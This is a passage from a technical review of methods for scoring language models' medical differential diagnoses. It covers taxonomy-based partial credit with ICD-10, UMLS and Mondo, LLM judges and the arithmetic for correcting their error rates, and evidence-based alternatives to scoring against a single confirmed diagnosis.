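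A chapter also contains very different diseases. One patient had a high-grade B-cell lymphoma (C83.30), and Bard's list included liver cancer (C22.0) and unspecified non-Hodgkin lymphoma (C85.9). Both are wrong if scored by category but right if scored by chapter, even though the second is much closer to the confirmed diagnosis. Scoring at the level between category and chapter would separate them, because ICD-10 puts lymphomas and cancers of the digestive organs in different groups.

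### Using a taxonomy to decide what matches

Other studies use the taxonomy as a matching rule, so each case is still either right or wrong. In the simulated oral examination by Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar, a more specific code than the confirmed one counts as an exact match. For example, E78.1 (high triglycerides) matches E78 (disorders of blood fats). A match is approximate if the code is broader than the confirmed one, such as I23 for I23.1, if the clinicians had accepted the diagnosis as an alternative for that case, or if an encoder scores the name as similar enough.

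This test reports exact and approximate accuracy separately, so nobody has to decide how many points a near miss is worth. Coding seems to have caused few problems, since a language model that sorted 738 failures by cause attributed only nine to ICD codes.

*Beyond English Benchmarks* (Souza, Melo and colleagues, 2026) uses the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) instead of ICD-10. A listed diagnosis counts if it is the same concept as one on the reference list, or is up to two levels above or below it. "Pneumonia" could therefore count for pneumococcal pneumonia. Pneumonia from a different bacterium is a sibling concept and gets no credit, whereas HDF1 would give it substantial credit.

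The four models in that study scored between 0.20 and 0.27 on a combined measure of precision and recall, across roughly 2,100 Brazilian case reports. These low scores are hard to interpret because another language model wrote the reference lists after reading the full case. A low score may only mean that the two models chose different reasonable alternatives.

A second comparison from the same study suggests that mapping names to concepts may miss real matches. When OpenAI's o3-mini gave a single diagnosis in English, another language model accepted it as correct in 64% of cases. When o3-mini gave a differential, the UMLS method found the confirmed diagnosis among the first five entries only about 45% of the time. Five entries should include the confirmed diagnosis more often than one. The language model may have accepted wrong answers, the UMLS method may have missed correct ones, or the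 different prompts used for the two tasks may have affected the results.

#### Rare genetic diseases

*Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of this kind, with 5,267 published cases covering 378 genetic diseases. The researchers described each patient with an average of 16 standard terms for signs and test results. Their program mapped every diagnosis on GPT-4's lists to Mondo, a taxonomy that links disease names from several catalogues, including those for rare diseases. GPT-4 ranked the correct disease first in 19.2% of cases and in the top ten in 32.5%.

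Mondo also let them merge genetic subtypes. Bardet–Biedl syndrome, an inherited disease that damages the retina and kidneys, has 22 numbered subtypes in their analysis, and the plain name counted as correct for all of them. The prompts contained no genetic results, so even an expert couldn't have identified the subtype from them. A good principle for any taxonomy is to require as much detail as the evidence can support.

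A revised version, *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (2025), appeared in the *European Journal of Human Genetics* in 2026. It compares seven language models on 5,213 cases with Exomiser, an established program that ranks genetic diseases by the patient's signs. The best of the seven, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the correct disease first in 23.6% of cases and in the top ten in 36.8%. Exomiser reached 35.5% and 58.5%. All seven models date from early 2025 or before, so the comparison doesn't show how current models would do.

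The scoring put the language models at a slight disadvantage. Exomiser outputs disease codes, but the models' answers had to be mapped to Mondo terms, and the program found a term for only about 94% to 96% of them. An entry without a term counts as wrong even if a doctor would accept it. This can't explain Exomiser's lead, because even if 6% of o1-preview's first entries had no term and all of those were correct, its top-1 accuracy would still have been just under 30%.

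### Neighbouring codes and similar diseases

Partial credit from a taxonomy is fair only if diseases with neighbouring codes are medically similar. Lim and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that conditions in one branch of ICD-10 typically share an organ system, a mechanism or a cause. That is often true, but ICD-10 groups some diseases by organ and others by cause, and gives each disease a single main position.

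Pulmonary tuberculosis (A15) is in the chapter for infectious diseases, and bacterial pneumonia (J15) is in the chapter for respiratory diseases. Both are bacterial infections of the lungs that cause cough and fever, and doctors regularly have to tell them apart. HDF1 gives no credit for naming one when the patient has the other.

The influenza patient shows the problem more fully. These are the scores for five possible single answers when the confirmed diagnosis is J11.1.

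| Answer | Code | HDF1 |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza A, identified by a test | J10.1 | 0.50 |
| Pneumonia | J18.9 | 0.50 |
| Deviated nasal septum | J34.2 | 0.25 |
| Covid-19 | U07.1 | 0 |
| Migraine | G43.9 | 0 |

Lim and colleagues use migraine as the example of a serious error for a patient with influenza. Covid-19 scores no better than migraine, because ICD-10 placed it in a chapter of codes for special purposes, and a crooked nasal septum scores higher than either. In one of their published cases, a young woman had fever, a sore throat and a cough, and a model that listed Covid-19 got no credit for it at any level.

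The first row has a different cause. ICD-10 places influenza with an identified virus (J10) beside J11, not under it, so a more specific and possibly correct answer scores the same as pneumonia. The lymphoma case has the same problem in reverse, since ICD-10 lists "unspecified" non-Hodgkin lymphoma beside the specific kinds instead of above them. An evaluator who wants to accept broader or narrower names can't rely on the tree to identify them.

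A dangerous mistake can also earn partial credit when the two diagnoses have neighbouring codes. Strokes from bleeding in the brain (I61) and from a blocked artery (I63) share a section, so mistaking one for the other scores about 0.50, although clot-dissolving drugs are suitable only for a blocked artery.

Diagnoses with several parts are also hard to score, because the evaluator may have to choose which part to code. The case of *Listeria* myocarditis from the GPT-4 study could be coded as A32.8, for listeriosis, or I41.0, for myocarditis in bacterial diseases. If viral myocarditis is coded as I41.1, it scores 0.75 against I41.0 and 0 against A32.8. In choosing the code, the evaluator decides whether the infection or the inflamed heart matters more, as physicians had to do when they graded the list.

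The distance between two diagnoses in a taxonomy is the same in both directions, but the harm from confusing them usually depends on which one is correct. Chouayfati and colleagues describe a model that diagnoses a tension headache (G44.2) in a patient with giant cell arteritis (M31.6), an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness. The mistake delays treatment. Diagnosing giant cell arteritis in a patient with a tension headache might lead to unnecessary blood tests and steroids, which is much less harmful. Any measure based only on the distance between the two codes scores both mistakes the same. For this reason, Chouayfati and colleagues treat an ICD-10 match as the minimum and add an index of harm.

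No one has tested how well HDF1 agrees with doctors' views of clinical usefulness, and Lim and colleagues list this as future work. Some indirect evidence comes from drug safety, where *Ontology-based Semantic Similarity Measures for Clustering Medical Concepts in Drug Safety* (2025) tested several measures of similarity between medical terms against an expert review of 6,347 terms. Measures based only on the path between two terms agreed less well with the experts than measures that also account for how informative the shared group is.

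HDF1 doesn't account for that second factor, since a shared chapter counts as much as a shared category. One remedy is to weight each group by its rarity, for instance by −log₂(p), where p is the share of all diagnoses that fall in it. In the H-DDx test, 532 of 2,140 diagnoses were respiratory, so that chapter would have a weight of 2.0. Only nine concerned the ear, so that chapter would have a weight of 7.9. Weighting wouldn't help with Covid-19 and influenza, though, because they share no group.

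*TrustMed-RL* (2026) awards partial credit on nearly the opposite basis. Its rubric for a language model gives nothing for shared anatomy or membership in the same broad disease family, but gives half marks for correctly naming one part of the diagnosis, such as the bacterium or a complication, without the core disease. Liver cancer would get no credit for the lymphoma patient, and "*Listeria* infection" would get half for the patient with myocarditis. This is closer to how a doctor would use the answers, but it again requires a grader to interpret each pair of names.

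### The case for a fixed rule

The best argument for a taxonomy is that anyone can repeat the scoring and see how it works. Reese and colleagues reviewed 36 earlier studies of diagnosis by language models and found that people judged the matches in 34 of them. They suspected that subjective matching partly explained why results varied widely even between studies that used the same NEJM cases. With a taxonomy, two teams that use the same codes and formula will get the same score from the same lists.

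H-DDx still depends on a language model, because GPT-4o chooses the codes. But GPT-4o isn't given the confirmed diagnosis, so it can't be lenient towards a close answer. Lim and colleagues also mapped each distinct name once and used the same table for all 22 models. If a doctor finds that the code for transient fatigue is wrong, one correction fixes every score that depends on it. A physician's lenient grade is much harder to find, and correcting it fixes only one case.

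Credit can be repeatable and still unfair. An answer of Covid-19 will score zero every time when the confirmed diagnosis is influenza. A taxonomy that allows a disease several parents would solve some of these problems, since pulmonary tuberculosis could then be listed under both infections and lung diseases. SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary for medical records, is built this way, and Lim and colleagues plan to try it. Until someone has compared such scores with doctors' judgements, the safest use of a taxonomy is probably to merge names that the evidence in the case can't distinguish, as Reese and colleagues did. Evaluators who also want to give credit for near misses can publish the accuracy at each level separately, along with the score of a fixed list, so that readers can see how much of a chapter-level result takes any diagnostic skill.

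## Language models as judges of a match

A taxonomy gives the same list the same score every time, but it can treat influenza and Covid-19 as unrelated. Physicians don't make that mistake, but they are slow and expensive. Many evaluators now use a language model instead, called a judge, to decide whether a listed diagnosis matches the confirmed one or to grade how close it is. The judge can read disease names however the tested model wrote them, so nobody has to map them to codes first.

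McDuff and colleagues used a language model as the judge to save time and money. Their study produced five lists for each of 302 cases, four by physicians and one by the model being tested. At the average lengths they report, those lists contain about 11,000 diagnoses to compare with the confirmed ones. Specialists did grade the lists, but hiring them again for every new model would be impractical. CPC-Bench requires even more grading. Four of its tasks depend on finding the confirmed diagnosis in a list, and a single model can produce nearly 3,000 lists across them. A physician who spent two minutes on each list would need about 100 hours per model. Buckley and colleagues also run a public leaderboard to which researchers can submit new models at any time.

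Researchers can also use a judge to apply one standard to systems that different people tested. Other physicians had already graded GPT-4's lists for 70 of the CPCs, so McDuff and colleagues ran their judge on both models' lists for those cases instead of comparing scores from two teams of graders. They note that their estimates differed from published ones for the same cases. A judge's score for one model therefore can't be compared with physicians' score for another.

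### One yes-or-no question per entry

McDuff and colleagues used Med-PaLM 2 to check each diagnosis on a list separately. A program inserted the predicted and true diagnoses into a fixed prompt that began "Is our predicted diagnosis correct (y/n)?" An output of "y" counted as a match, and the position of the first match gave the rank.

For the Behçet patient in the GPT-4 study, the program would send the judge ten questions, one for each diagnosis on the list. The first would be whether "neuro-Behçet disease" is correct when the true diagnosis is "encephalitis due to Behçet disease", and the last would be the same question about multiple sclerosis. The judge receives neither the case nor the rest of the list, so the order and number of entries can't influence a verdict. Each verdict is also easy to check, because it concerns only two names.

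But the prompt contains no matching rule. It doesn't specify whether "myocarditis" is correct for a patient with *Listeria* myocarditis, so the answer depends on the judge's training, and two judges given the same prompt could apply different rules. Without the case record, the judge also can't check added details, such as the name of a bacterium.

McDuff and colleagues describe the judge's results and the specialists' as "broadly comparable" but give no kappa or error rates. A rough comparison is possible because their paper reports top-k results, which it attributes to the judge, and separately reports how often specialists gave a list the top grade, meaning that the list included the correct diagnosis.

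| Who wrote the list | Entries on average | Judge found a match | Specialists gave the top grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 10 requested | 59% | 54% |
| Physicians with the model | 7.6 | 52% | 49% |
| Physicians without help | 6.4 | 34% | 33% |

The last figure averages two groups of physicians, at 37% and 29%. The judge accepted more of the model's lists than the specialists did, by about five percentage points, but only slightly more of the physicians' unaided lists. Longer lists give a judge more chances to accept a wrong entry, which may partly explain the gap. The judge and the tested model are also both versions of PaLM 2, so the judge may have accepted that model's phrasing more readily. The gap may also be noise, since five points is only 15 cases. Even where the totals are similar, the judge and the specialists may have accepted different lists.

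### One question about the whole list

CPC-Bench uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to judge whether the confirmed diagnosis appears in a list and at what rank. Most models write their ten diagnoses in a fixed format that a program can read, but Dr. CaBot's must first be extracted from its prose.

Judging the whole list at once takes one verdict, while judging each entry separately takes ten. It also lets the judge choose between entries. Suppose a list has "myocarditis" in second place and "*Listeria* myocarditis" in fourth. A lenient judge that sees one entry at a time would accept the second and record a rank of 2. A judge that sees both might choose the fourth as the real match and record a rank of 4. Both designs would then count the list as a hit, but only the entry-by-entry design would count it towards top-3 accuracy.

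Buckley and colleagues checked their judge on 1,467 differentials that three physicians had annotated for earlier studies. The judge's accuracy was 86% and its F1 score was 89%. F1 combines precision (the share of the judge's matches that physicians confirmed) with recall (the share of the physicians' matches that the judge found). If *a* is the share of lists on which both found a match and *d* is the share on which they disagreed,

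F1 = 2a / (2a + d)

The judge and the physicians disagreed on 14% of the lists, or roughly 205. Combined with the F1 score of 0.89, this implies that they agreed the diagnosis was present in about 57% of the lists and absent from 29%, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.70.

Those two percentages could describe a strict judge or a lenient one. If all the disagreements were matches that the judge missed, it found 80% of the correct lists and never accepted a wrong one. If they were all false matches, it found every correct list but also accepted about a third of the wrong ones. A strict judge would lower a model's score and a lenient one would raise it, so an evaluator needs to know how many errors are of each kind.

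### A rubric and the case file

Nori and colleagues gave their judge much more information. In SDBench, OpenAI's o3 receives the single confirmed diagnosis, the full case file and the physicians' five-grade rubric, on which a 4 or 5 counts as correct. It can use the case file to check extra detail in an answer, such as which bacterium grew in the blood cultures.

To test the judge, physicians working with the research team graded two sets of 56 diagnoses from the same 56 cases. One set came from the most accurate AI system in the study and the other from physicians, with one randomly chosen answer per case. After converting the grades to correct or incorrect, Nori and colleagues found a kappa between the judge and the graders of 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the physicians'. The judge and the graders disagreed on five diagnoses in all, and on four of them the graders thought the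 judge had been too strict.

The judge was almost as reliable on the AI's diagnoses as on the physicians', despite the lower kappa. The five disagreements fit both kappas only if three were among the AI's diagnoses and two among the physicians', which puts raw agreement at 95% and 96%, respectively. The AI's kappa is lower mainly because nearly all its answers were right, and such lopsided verdicts raise the agreement expected by chance.

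By the same arithmetic, the graders can have rejected only four or five of the AI's 56 diagnoses, so the check included almost no wrong AI answers for the judge to accept by mistake. With only four wrong answers, a judge that accepts a third of all wrong answers would still reject all four about one time in five. The judge did well on the 46 or 47 wrong answers in the physicians' set, but an AI's wrong answers may be closer to the confirmed diagnosis than a physician's, which would make them harder to judge.

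### A rubric for each case

A general rubric leaves the judge to decide which details matter for a particular disease. *DDx-TRACE* (2026), a test built from 211 published neuroradiology cases, leaves less to the judge by giving each case its own rubric. GPT-5.2 drafted the rubrics from the case reports, and physicians corrected them. The tested model requests scans one at a time, revises a list of four diagnoses after each request, and finally names the disease and its location.

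One *DDx-TRACE* patient had cerebral amyloid angiopathy–related inflammation, which was also the confirmed diagnosis in the GPT-4 study's example of a Bond grade of 2. The rubric for this patient is roughly as follows.

| Score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 3 | Cerebral amyloid angiopathy–related inflammation |
| 2 | A less specific equivalent, such as "inflammatory CAA" |
| 1 | A plausible alternative, such as a particular viral brain infection, or amyloid angiopathy without the inflammation |
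| 0 | An unrelated diagnosis, or none |

With this rubric, a judge doesn't have to guess how much credit to give the word "inflammation", but the rubric can't cover every answer. GPT-4's first entry for its patient was autoimmune encephalitis, which isn't among the rubric's examples, so a judge would have to choose between 0 and 1.

The main judge is Google's Gemini 3 Flash. It receives the rubric, a reference list of reasonable diagnoses and every diagnosis that the model being scored proposed along the way. It must give a short reason for each score, and its prompt includes an instruction not to accept a diagnosis merely because it is clinically plausible.

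A second judge scores the same answers with an ordinary program instead of a language model. The program removes punctuation and filler words, standardises spelling and abbreviations, and compares each diagnosis with sets of exact, near and acceptable answers from the rubric and the reference list. The same input always gets the same score, and a programmer can trace why. However, the program can miss a correct synonym that nobody anticipated.

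*DDx-TRACE* also compares several judges with a human reference, counting scores of 0 and 1 as unacceptable and scores of 2 and 3 as acceptable.

| Judge | Agreement with Gemini 3 Flash | Agreement with the human reference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 91% | 70% |
| Rule-based program | 66% | 65% |

These are raw percentages, averaged over the scores for the diagnosis, its location, the final list and the intermediate diagnoses, so they don't measure diagnosis matching alone. They still show that Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 mostly disagreed with the human reference on the same answers. If each had disagreed with it independently on about 26% of verdicts, the two models would have agreed with each other only about 61% of the time, but they agreed 94% of the time.

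Either the language models share the same misjudgements, or the human reference was unusual on those answers. A second human grader could help show which. Until then, the 94% is evidence that changing the judge would barely alter the scores, but not that the scores are right.

### How a judge's errors move the score

The effect on accuracy depends on two error rates, and *Evaluating ChatGPT-4's Accuracy in Identifying Final Diagnoses Within Differential Diagnoses* (Hirosawa, 2024) gives enough detail to calculate both. For each of 392 published case reports, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Meta's LLaMA 2 each wrote a ten-entry list, 1,176 in total. GPT-4 then judged whether each list contained the confirmed diagnosis, and at what position, without seeing the case. Two physicians who didn't know which AI had written each list did the same, and a third settled their disagreements.

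| | Judge: on the list | Judge: not on the list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: on the list | 636 | 189 | 825 |
| Physicians: not on the list | 21 | 330 | 351 |

GPT-4 agreed with the physicians on 82% of the lists (kappa 0.63), while the two physicians had agreed with each other on 89% (kappa 0.75). Measured against the physicians' final verdicts, GPT-4 recognised 636 of the 825 correct lists, a sensitivity of 77%, and accepted 21 of the 351 wrong ones, a false-positive rate of 6%. It was therefore stricter than the physicians, judging that 56% of the lists included the confirmed diagnosis, compared with their 70%.

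The formula that connects the two figures is the one that applies to strict and lenient physicians. If p is the true accuracy, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate,

observed accuracy = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Here that gives 0.70 × 0.77 + 0.30 × 0.06, or about 0.56. Anyone who knows s and f can run the calculation backwards:

p = (observed accuracy − f) / (s − f)

If this judge reported 50% for a new model, the corrected estimate would be (0.50 − 0.06) / (0.77 − 0.06), or about 62%.

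A strict judge also limits how high a model can score. With this one, even a model that included the right diagnosis every time would score only 77%. Differences between models shrink as well, as they do with physicians' grading errors, so a ten-point lead would look like seven. As models approach perfect accuracy, missed matches become the main source of scoring error because few wrong lists remain for the judge to accept.

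The correction depends on accurate estimates of s and f. OpenAI's o3 had a top-10 accuracy of 84% on CPC-Bench, according to a judge that disagreed with physicians on 14% of lists in the earlier check. If all those disagreements were false matches, and the same error rates applied to o3's lists, o3's true accuracy would be about 76%. If half were false matches and half were missed matches, it would be about 93%. If all were missed matches, the formula gives an impossible 105%, so at least one of the assumptions behind that figure must be wrong.

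A small check of the judge gives an imprecise estimate of its false-positive rate, particularly when the model being tested is strong and produces few wrong lists. A random sample of 100 lists from a model with 84% accuracy would contain about 16 that miss the confirmed diagnosis. If the judge accepted one of those 16, its estimated false-positive rate would be 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 30%.

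### Ten chances of a false match

Entry-by-entry judging has an additional problem, because a wrong list becomes a hit if the judge accepts any one of its entries. Suppose the judge accepts 2% of wrong entries. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong entries is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ᵏ

The chance is 2% for a single entry and 18% for ten, so top-10 accuracy is distorted much more than top-1. Here is the effect on an invented model, assuming the judge never misses a true match.

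| Measure | True accuracy | Wrong lists marked as right | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | 40% | 2% | 41% |
| Top-3 | 50% | 6% | 53% |
| Top-5 | 55% | 10% | 59% |
| Top-10 | 60% | 18% | 67% |

If the judge also rejects one correct entry in ten, reported top-1 accuracy falls to 37%, below the true figure, while top-10 accuracy is still too high at 62%. A false match elsewhere in a long list can hide a missed one. Accuracy would appear to rise 25 points from top-1 to top-10, although the real rise is 20.

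False matches also favor longer lists. If a judge wrongly accepted 2% of incorrect entries, it would accept 18% of ten-entry lists that lack the confirmed diagnosis, but only about 12% of such lists with 6.4 entries, the average length of the unaided physicians' lists in the study by McDuff and colleagues. A model that lists ten entries could therefore gain a few percentage points on the physicians without finding more correct diagnoses.

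The 18% figure assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. Some lists contain several diagnoses closely related to the confirmed one, and a judge that wrongly accepts one of them may accept the others too. If false matches cluster in this way, fewer wrong lists would pass. In the extreme case, if the judge accepts either every entry on a wrong list or none, only 2% of wrong lists would pass.

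A judge that reads the whole list makes one decision, so its error rate doesn't automatically rise with each added entry. In Hirosawa's study, GPT-4 accepted 6% of wrong ten-entry lists. To match that rate, a judge that checks each entry separately and makes independent errors could accept only about 0.6% of wrong entries. This may not be difficult, because most entries on a wrong list are nothing like the confirmed diagnosis. But 98% accuracy per entry isn't enough to show that the top-10 figures are reliable.

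### Judges from the same model family

A judge may favour answers from its own model or a closely related one, perhaps because their phrasing resembles its own. Such pairings are common. For example, Med-PaLM 2 judged another version of PaLM 2, and o3 judged an AI system that ran on o3. The o3 judge's errors were mostly on the strict side, so there is no sign that it favoured the system's answers, but the sample was small.

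Hirosawa reports that GPT-4's kappa with the physicians was 0.47 on lists written by an earlier version of GPT-4, 0.67 on Bard's lists and 0.63 on LLaMA 2's. Agreement was lowest on the lists from the judge's own model family. The confidence interval printed for Bard, 0.52 to 0.73, may be a copying error, because it is identical to LLaMA 2's and isn't centred on 0.67.

Low agreement on GPT-4's lists could mean that the judge accepted too many wrong lists or rejected too many right ones, and kappa doesn't distinguish these opposite biases. Kappa would also be lower on GPT-4's lists if more of them contained the confirmed diagnosis, even if the judge's error rates were the same. A test for favouritism has to compare the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate for each model. If a judge accepted 12% of a related model's wrong lists and 6% of an unrelated model's, and both models were right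 60% of the time, the related model would gain about 2.4 percentage points over the other.

### Borrowed validation

Checking a judge requires physicians, an expense the judge was supposed to avoid, so evaluators often cite someone else's check. Wu and colleagues copied the one-line prompt from McDuff and colleagues word for word and described it as validated, with high concordance with human raters. But they replaced Med-PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which they chose for speed and accuracy. The earlier check tested Med-PaLM 2's verdicts, and GPT-4o-mini may apply a different matching rule when given the same prompt.

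The task was also different. McDuff and colleagues judged entries from one list, while Wu and colleagues judged the final answers from ten separate runs. Most of their cases also came from journals other than the NEJM.

Wu and colleagues checked a language-model judge against a physician, who agreed with 84 of its 89 verdicts (94%). Those verdicts, on whether a model's reasoning included the reasons given in a case report, came from another model, o4-mini. Recognising a reason in a long text is a different skill from deciding whether two disease names are equivalent, so the 94% agreement doesn't show how reliable the diagnostic accuracy figures are.

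Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Me-LLaMA*, used GPT-4o to score a family of medical models on the 70 CPCs from the GPT-4 study. They too relied on earlier evidence that automatic scoring is comparable to human evaluation. OpenAI made both the judge and the commercial models in the comparison, ChatGPT and GPT-4. An internal medicine clinician also scored top-1 and top-5 accuracy by hand.

Agreement can change even when the judge and the method stay the same. In an earlier study by Hirosawa's group, GPT-4 agreed with physicians on 236 of 246 lists (96%), with a kappa of 0.86. When the same method was used on the 1,176 lists, agreement fell to 82% and kappa to 0.63. The earlier cases all came from the group's own hospital department, and physicians had written some of the lists. Someone relying on the first study to justify using GPT-4 on the second set would have expected it to disagree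 with physicians on about one list in 25, but it disagreed on more than one in six.

An error of that size could explain much of the gap between o3's top-1 accuracy on CPC-Bench (60%) and its single-answer accuracy on CPCs in the work by Wu and colleagues (43%). If the true accuracy were 60%, scoring by a judge with the error rates from Hirosawa's larger study would give 49%, which would explain 11 of the 17 points. However, it is unknown whether GPT-4o-mini was that strict, and the prompts and cases also differed.

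Buckley and colleagues took more care when they reused a judge for another purpose. CPC-Bench also has GPT-4.1 grade plans for further testing, and they checked those grades against a separate set of 112 physician scores instead of assuming the judge would be as accurate as it was on diagnoses. Its accuracy was 84%, close to its 86% on diagnoses.

### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to score every system with the same judge, keeping the exact model version, the prompt, the settings and the program that reads the output fixed. *DDx-TRACE* runs its judge at a temperature of 0, which makes the output as repeatable as the model allows, and publishes the prompts. A judge can easily change during a study. Hirosawa's study collected GPT-4's verdicts through the chat service between 11 September and 6 October 2023, and they came from two versions of the model. If a company withdraws the judge,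 the evaluator has to rescore the old lists with the replacement before adding new systems to the comparison.

A frozen judge will repeat its mistakes faithfully, so physicians still need to check a sample of its verdicts for each system in the comparison. They shouldn't know which system wrote a list or what the judge decided. Sampling the judge's acceptances and rejections separately ensures that the check includes enough of both. Suppose a judge accepts 320 of a model's 400 lists, for an observed accuracy of 80%. Physicians read 60 of the accepted lists and find three wrong, then read 60 of the rejected lists and find 15 that should have passed. The corrected accuracy is

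0.80 × (57/60) + 0.20 × (15/60) = 0.81

This takes 120 readings instead of 400 and doesn't rely on error rates from another study. The check has a margin of error of about five points either way, so it could confirm a ten-point lead over another system but not a two-point one.

Adding a second language model is a weaker check than it appears. In *DDx-TRACE*, Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts differed from GPT-5.4's about 6% of the time but from the human reference 26% of the time. Sending every disagreement between the two models to a physician would therefore have caught less than a quarter of the verdicts that differed from the human reference. The rule-based program differed from Gemini on 34% of verdicts, so using it to choose which verdicts to review would send physicians about a third of them, many of them unnecessarily. It may still be worthwhile in a small test, because a program that compares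 words is less likely to share a language model's errors.

Evaluators should also publish the verdicts. A useful file needs only the confirmed diagnosis, each listed diagnosis, the judge's decision and the reason for it. The *DDx-TRACE* run logs include the judge's outputs, and Hirosawa's study published the lists with their confirmed diagnoses. The NEJM's copyright prevents researchers from releasing whole CPCs, but a table of disease names reproduces very little of them. With such a file, a doctor who thinks "myocarditis" shouldn't count for the *Listeria* patient can change that verdict for every system and recalculate the scores.

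## What one confirmed answer cannot measure

Even a judge that never misread a disease name would only compare the list with the disease the patient turned out to have. The model wrote the list earlier, with less evidence, when several diseases were still possible. A list can therefore be sensible but miss the confirmed diagnosis, or include it despite being poor.

### A reasonable list that scores zero

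In an invented case, a 60-year-old man has sudden chest pain and breathlessness two weeks after a hip operation. The following percentages, also invented, are the shares of people with exactly his findings who have each disease.

| Diagnosis | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 15% |
| Heart attack | 10% |
| Aortic dissection (a tear in the wall of the body's main artery) | 4% |
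| Pulmonary-artery sarcoma (a rare tumour that can look like a clot on a scan) | 1% |

Model A lists the first four in that order, and Model B lists only the sarcoma. If this man has the sarcoma, A scores zero at top-1 and top-10, and B gets full marks on both. Yet a doctor who acted on B's list would have ignored a clot that was 70 times as likely as the sarcoma. The score also doesn't show whether B's answer was based on something in the history or was a guess.

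The usual reply is that luck evens out. Over 100 such patients, A would be right at top-1 about 70 times and B once, so the confirmed diagnoses would put the two models in the right order. This is a good reply if the test cases resemble the patients doctors see, but CPCs don't. Buckley and colleagues describe them as highly curated, with a bias towards rare diseases and unusual presentations of common ones. Suppose a journal is 100 times as likely to print this man's case if he has the sarcoma. The sarcoma's share of the printed cases is then

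(0.01 × 100) / (0.01 × 100 + 0.99) ≈ 50%

and pulmonary embolism's share falls to 0.70 / 1.99, or 35%. Model B now wins at top-1, by 50% to 35%, although it would be dangerous in a hospital. The prompt in the GPT-4 study described how the conferences work, which may itself have encouraged rarer answers.

Reasonable answers often score zero for ordinary patients too. *Comparison of Two Symptom Checkers (Ada and Symptoma) in the Emergency Department* scored the same suggestions in two ways. Ada's first suggestion was identical to the patient's diagnosis in 14% of cases, and identical or plausible in 58%. In about 44% of cases, its first suggestion was plausible but would count as a miss under a strict matching rule. Some of these suggestions may have been the right disease under a less specific name, rather than reasonable guesses that turned out wrong.

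### Judging a list by the evidence at the time

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* uses only the evidence available at the time, so a defensible list would lose no points just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't ranked first. For the invented patient, model A could score 4 out of 5 whichever disease he had, or 5 if it also explained which findings favoured each candidate. Model B would score 1 because it left out a dangerous disease that the evidence pointed to.

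The rubric leaves clinicians to decide what a good list must include in each case, and nobody has yet tested whether two clinicians would give the same grades.

In *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied part of this idea to 184 intensive-care patients in Shenzhen. Three senior specialists diagnosed each patient twice, once using only the first 24 hours of data and once using the full record up to discharge. Four models from 2025 did the same, and the researchers compared each model's first-listed diagnosis with the specialists' main diagnosis for the same stage.

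| Model | First 24 hours | Full record |
|---|---|---|
| Qiyuan 3.0.1 | 68.5% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68.5% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 58.2% | 51.6% |

All four scored slightly higher with less information, though none of the differences was statistically significant. On CPC-Bench, by contrast, o3's accuracy roughly doubled as it received more of the history. The correct answer there was always the final diagnosis, so an early list could be marked wrong just because the decisive test hadn't happened yet. The two tests differ in many other ways, but a rise like o3's clearly reflects both better diagnosis and an answer that becomes easier to identify.

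In Shenzhen, the same three specialists wrote both sets of answers. Unless they always wrote the early answer first, knowing how the illness developed could have influenced it.

It takes less work to keep the recorded diagnoses and remove those that nobody could have reached. For *EarlyDx*, a language model compared 242,729 recorded emergency diagnoses with the evidence available when each patient was admitted. It found direct support, such as a scan or a laboratory result, for 32.7% and indirect support for 37.0%. The other 30.4% could not be derived from that evidence, for example because a culture result came back later. A model that identified every derivable diagnosis would have found only about 70% of the full set. The main score uses only the diagnoses with direct support.

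This makes the target fairer, but the language model had each recorded diagnosis while it looked for evidence, which makes support easier to find. Four clinicians rechecked its classifications, and the ranking of the systems stayed the same under a stricter standard that they had confirmed. The method also doesn't add alternative diagnoses. If a doctor was right to suspect a disease and later ruled it out, a system that lists it is still marked wrong for that entry.

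### Relevance and comprehensiveness

Researchers were scoring the rest of the list long before language models. Berner, Webster and colleagues (1994), in *Performance of four computer-based diagnostic systems*, tested the programs DXplain, Iliad, Meditel and QMR on 105 difficult cases. Ten expert clinicians prepared the cases from real patients and listed reasonable diagnoses for each. Besides checking for the correct diagnosis, the researchers calculated relevance and comprehensiveness, which correspond to precision and recall. Relevance is the share of a program's suggestions that the experts considered reasonable, and comprehensiveness is the share of the experts' list that the program suggested.

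The programs included the correct diagnosis in 52% to 71% of cases, but only 19% to 37% of their suggestions were relevant. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* argues that planning tests around such lists would be impractical and expose patients to undue risks. The lists also left out many relevant diagnoses. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* gives comprehensiveness scores of 27% to 39% for the same four programs.

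The extra scores are needed because a hit on the confirmed diagnosis does not reliably indicate a good list. Berner, Jackson and Algina (1996), in *Relationships Among Performance Scores of Four Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, examined how the scores were related in the same 105 cases. Finding the correct diagnosis was related to comprehensiveness for all four programs, but it was not consistently related to the other measures across programs. A hit is therefore some evidence that a list covers the reasonable possibilities, but weaker evidence that its entries are worth a doctor's time.

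McDuff and colleagues used similar measures for their PaLM 2 model. Besides rating appropriateness, the specialists compared each list with their own list and graded its comprehensiveness from 1 to 4. They gave 55% of the model's lists the top grade, meaning the list contained every reasonable candidate.

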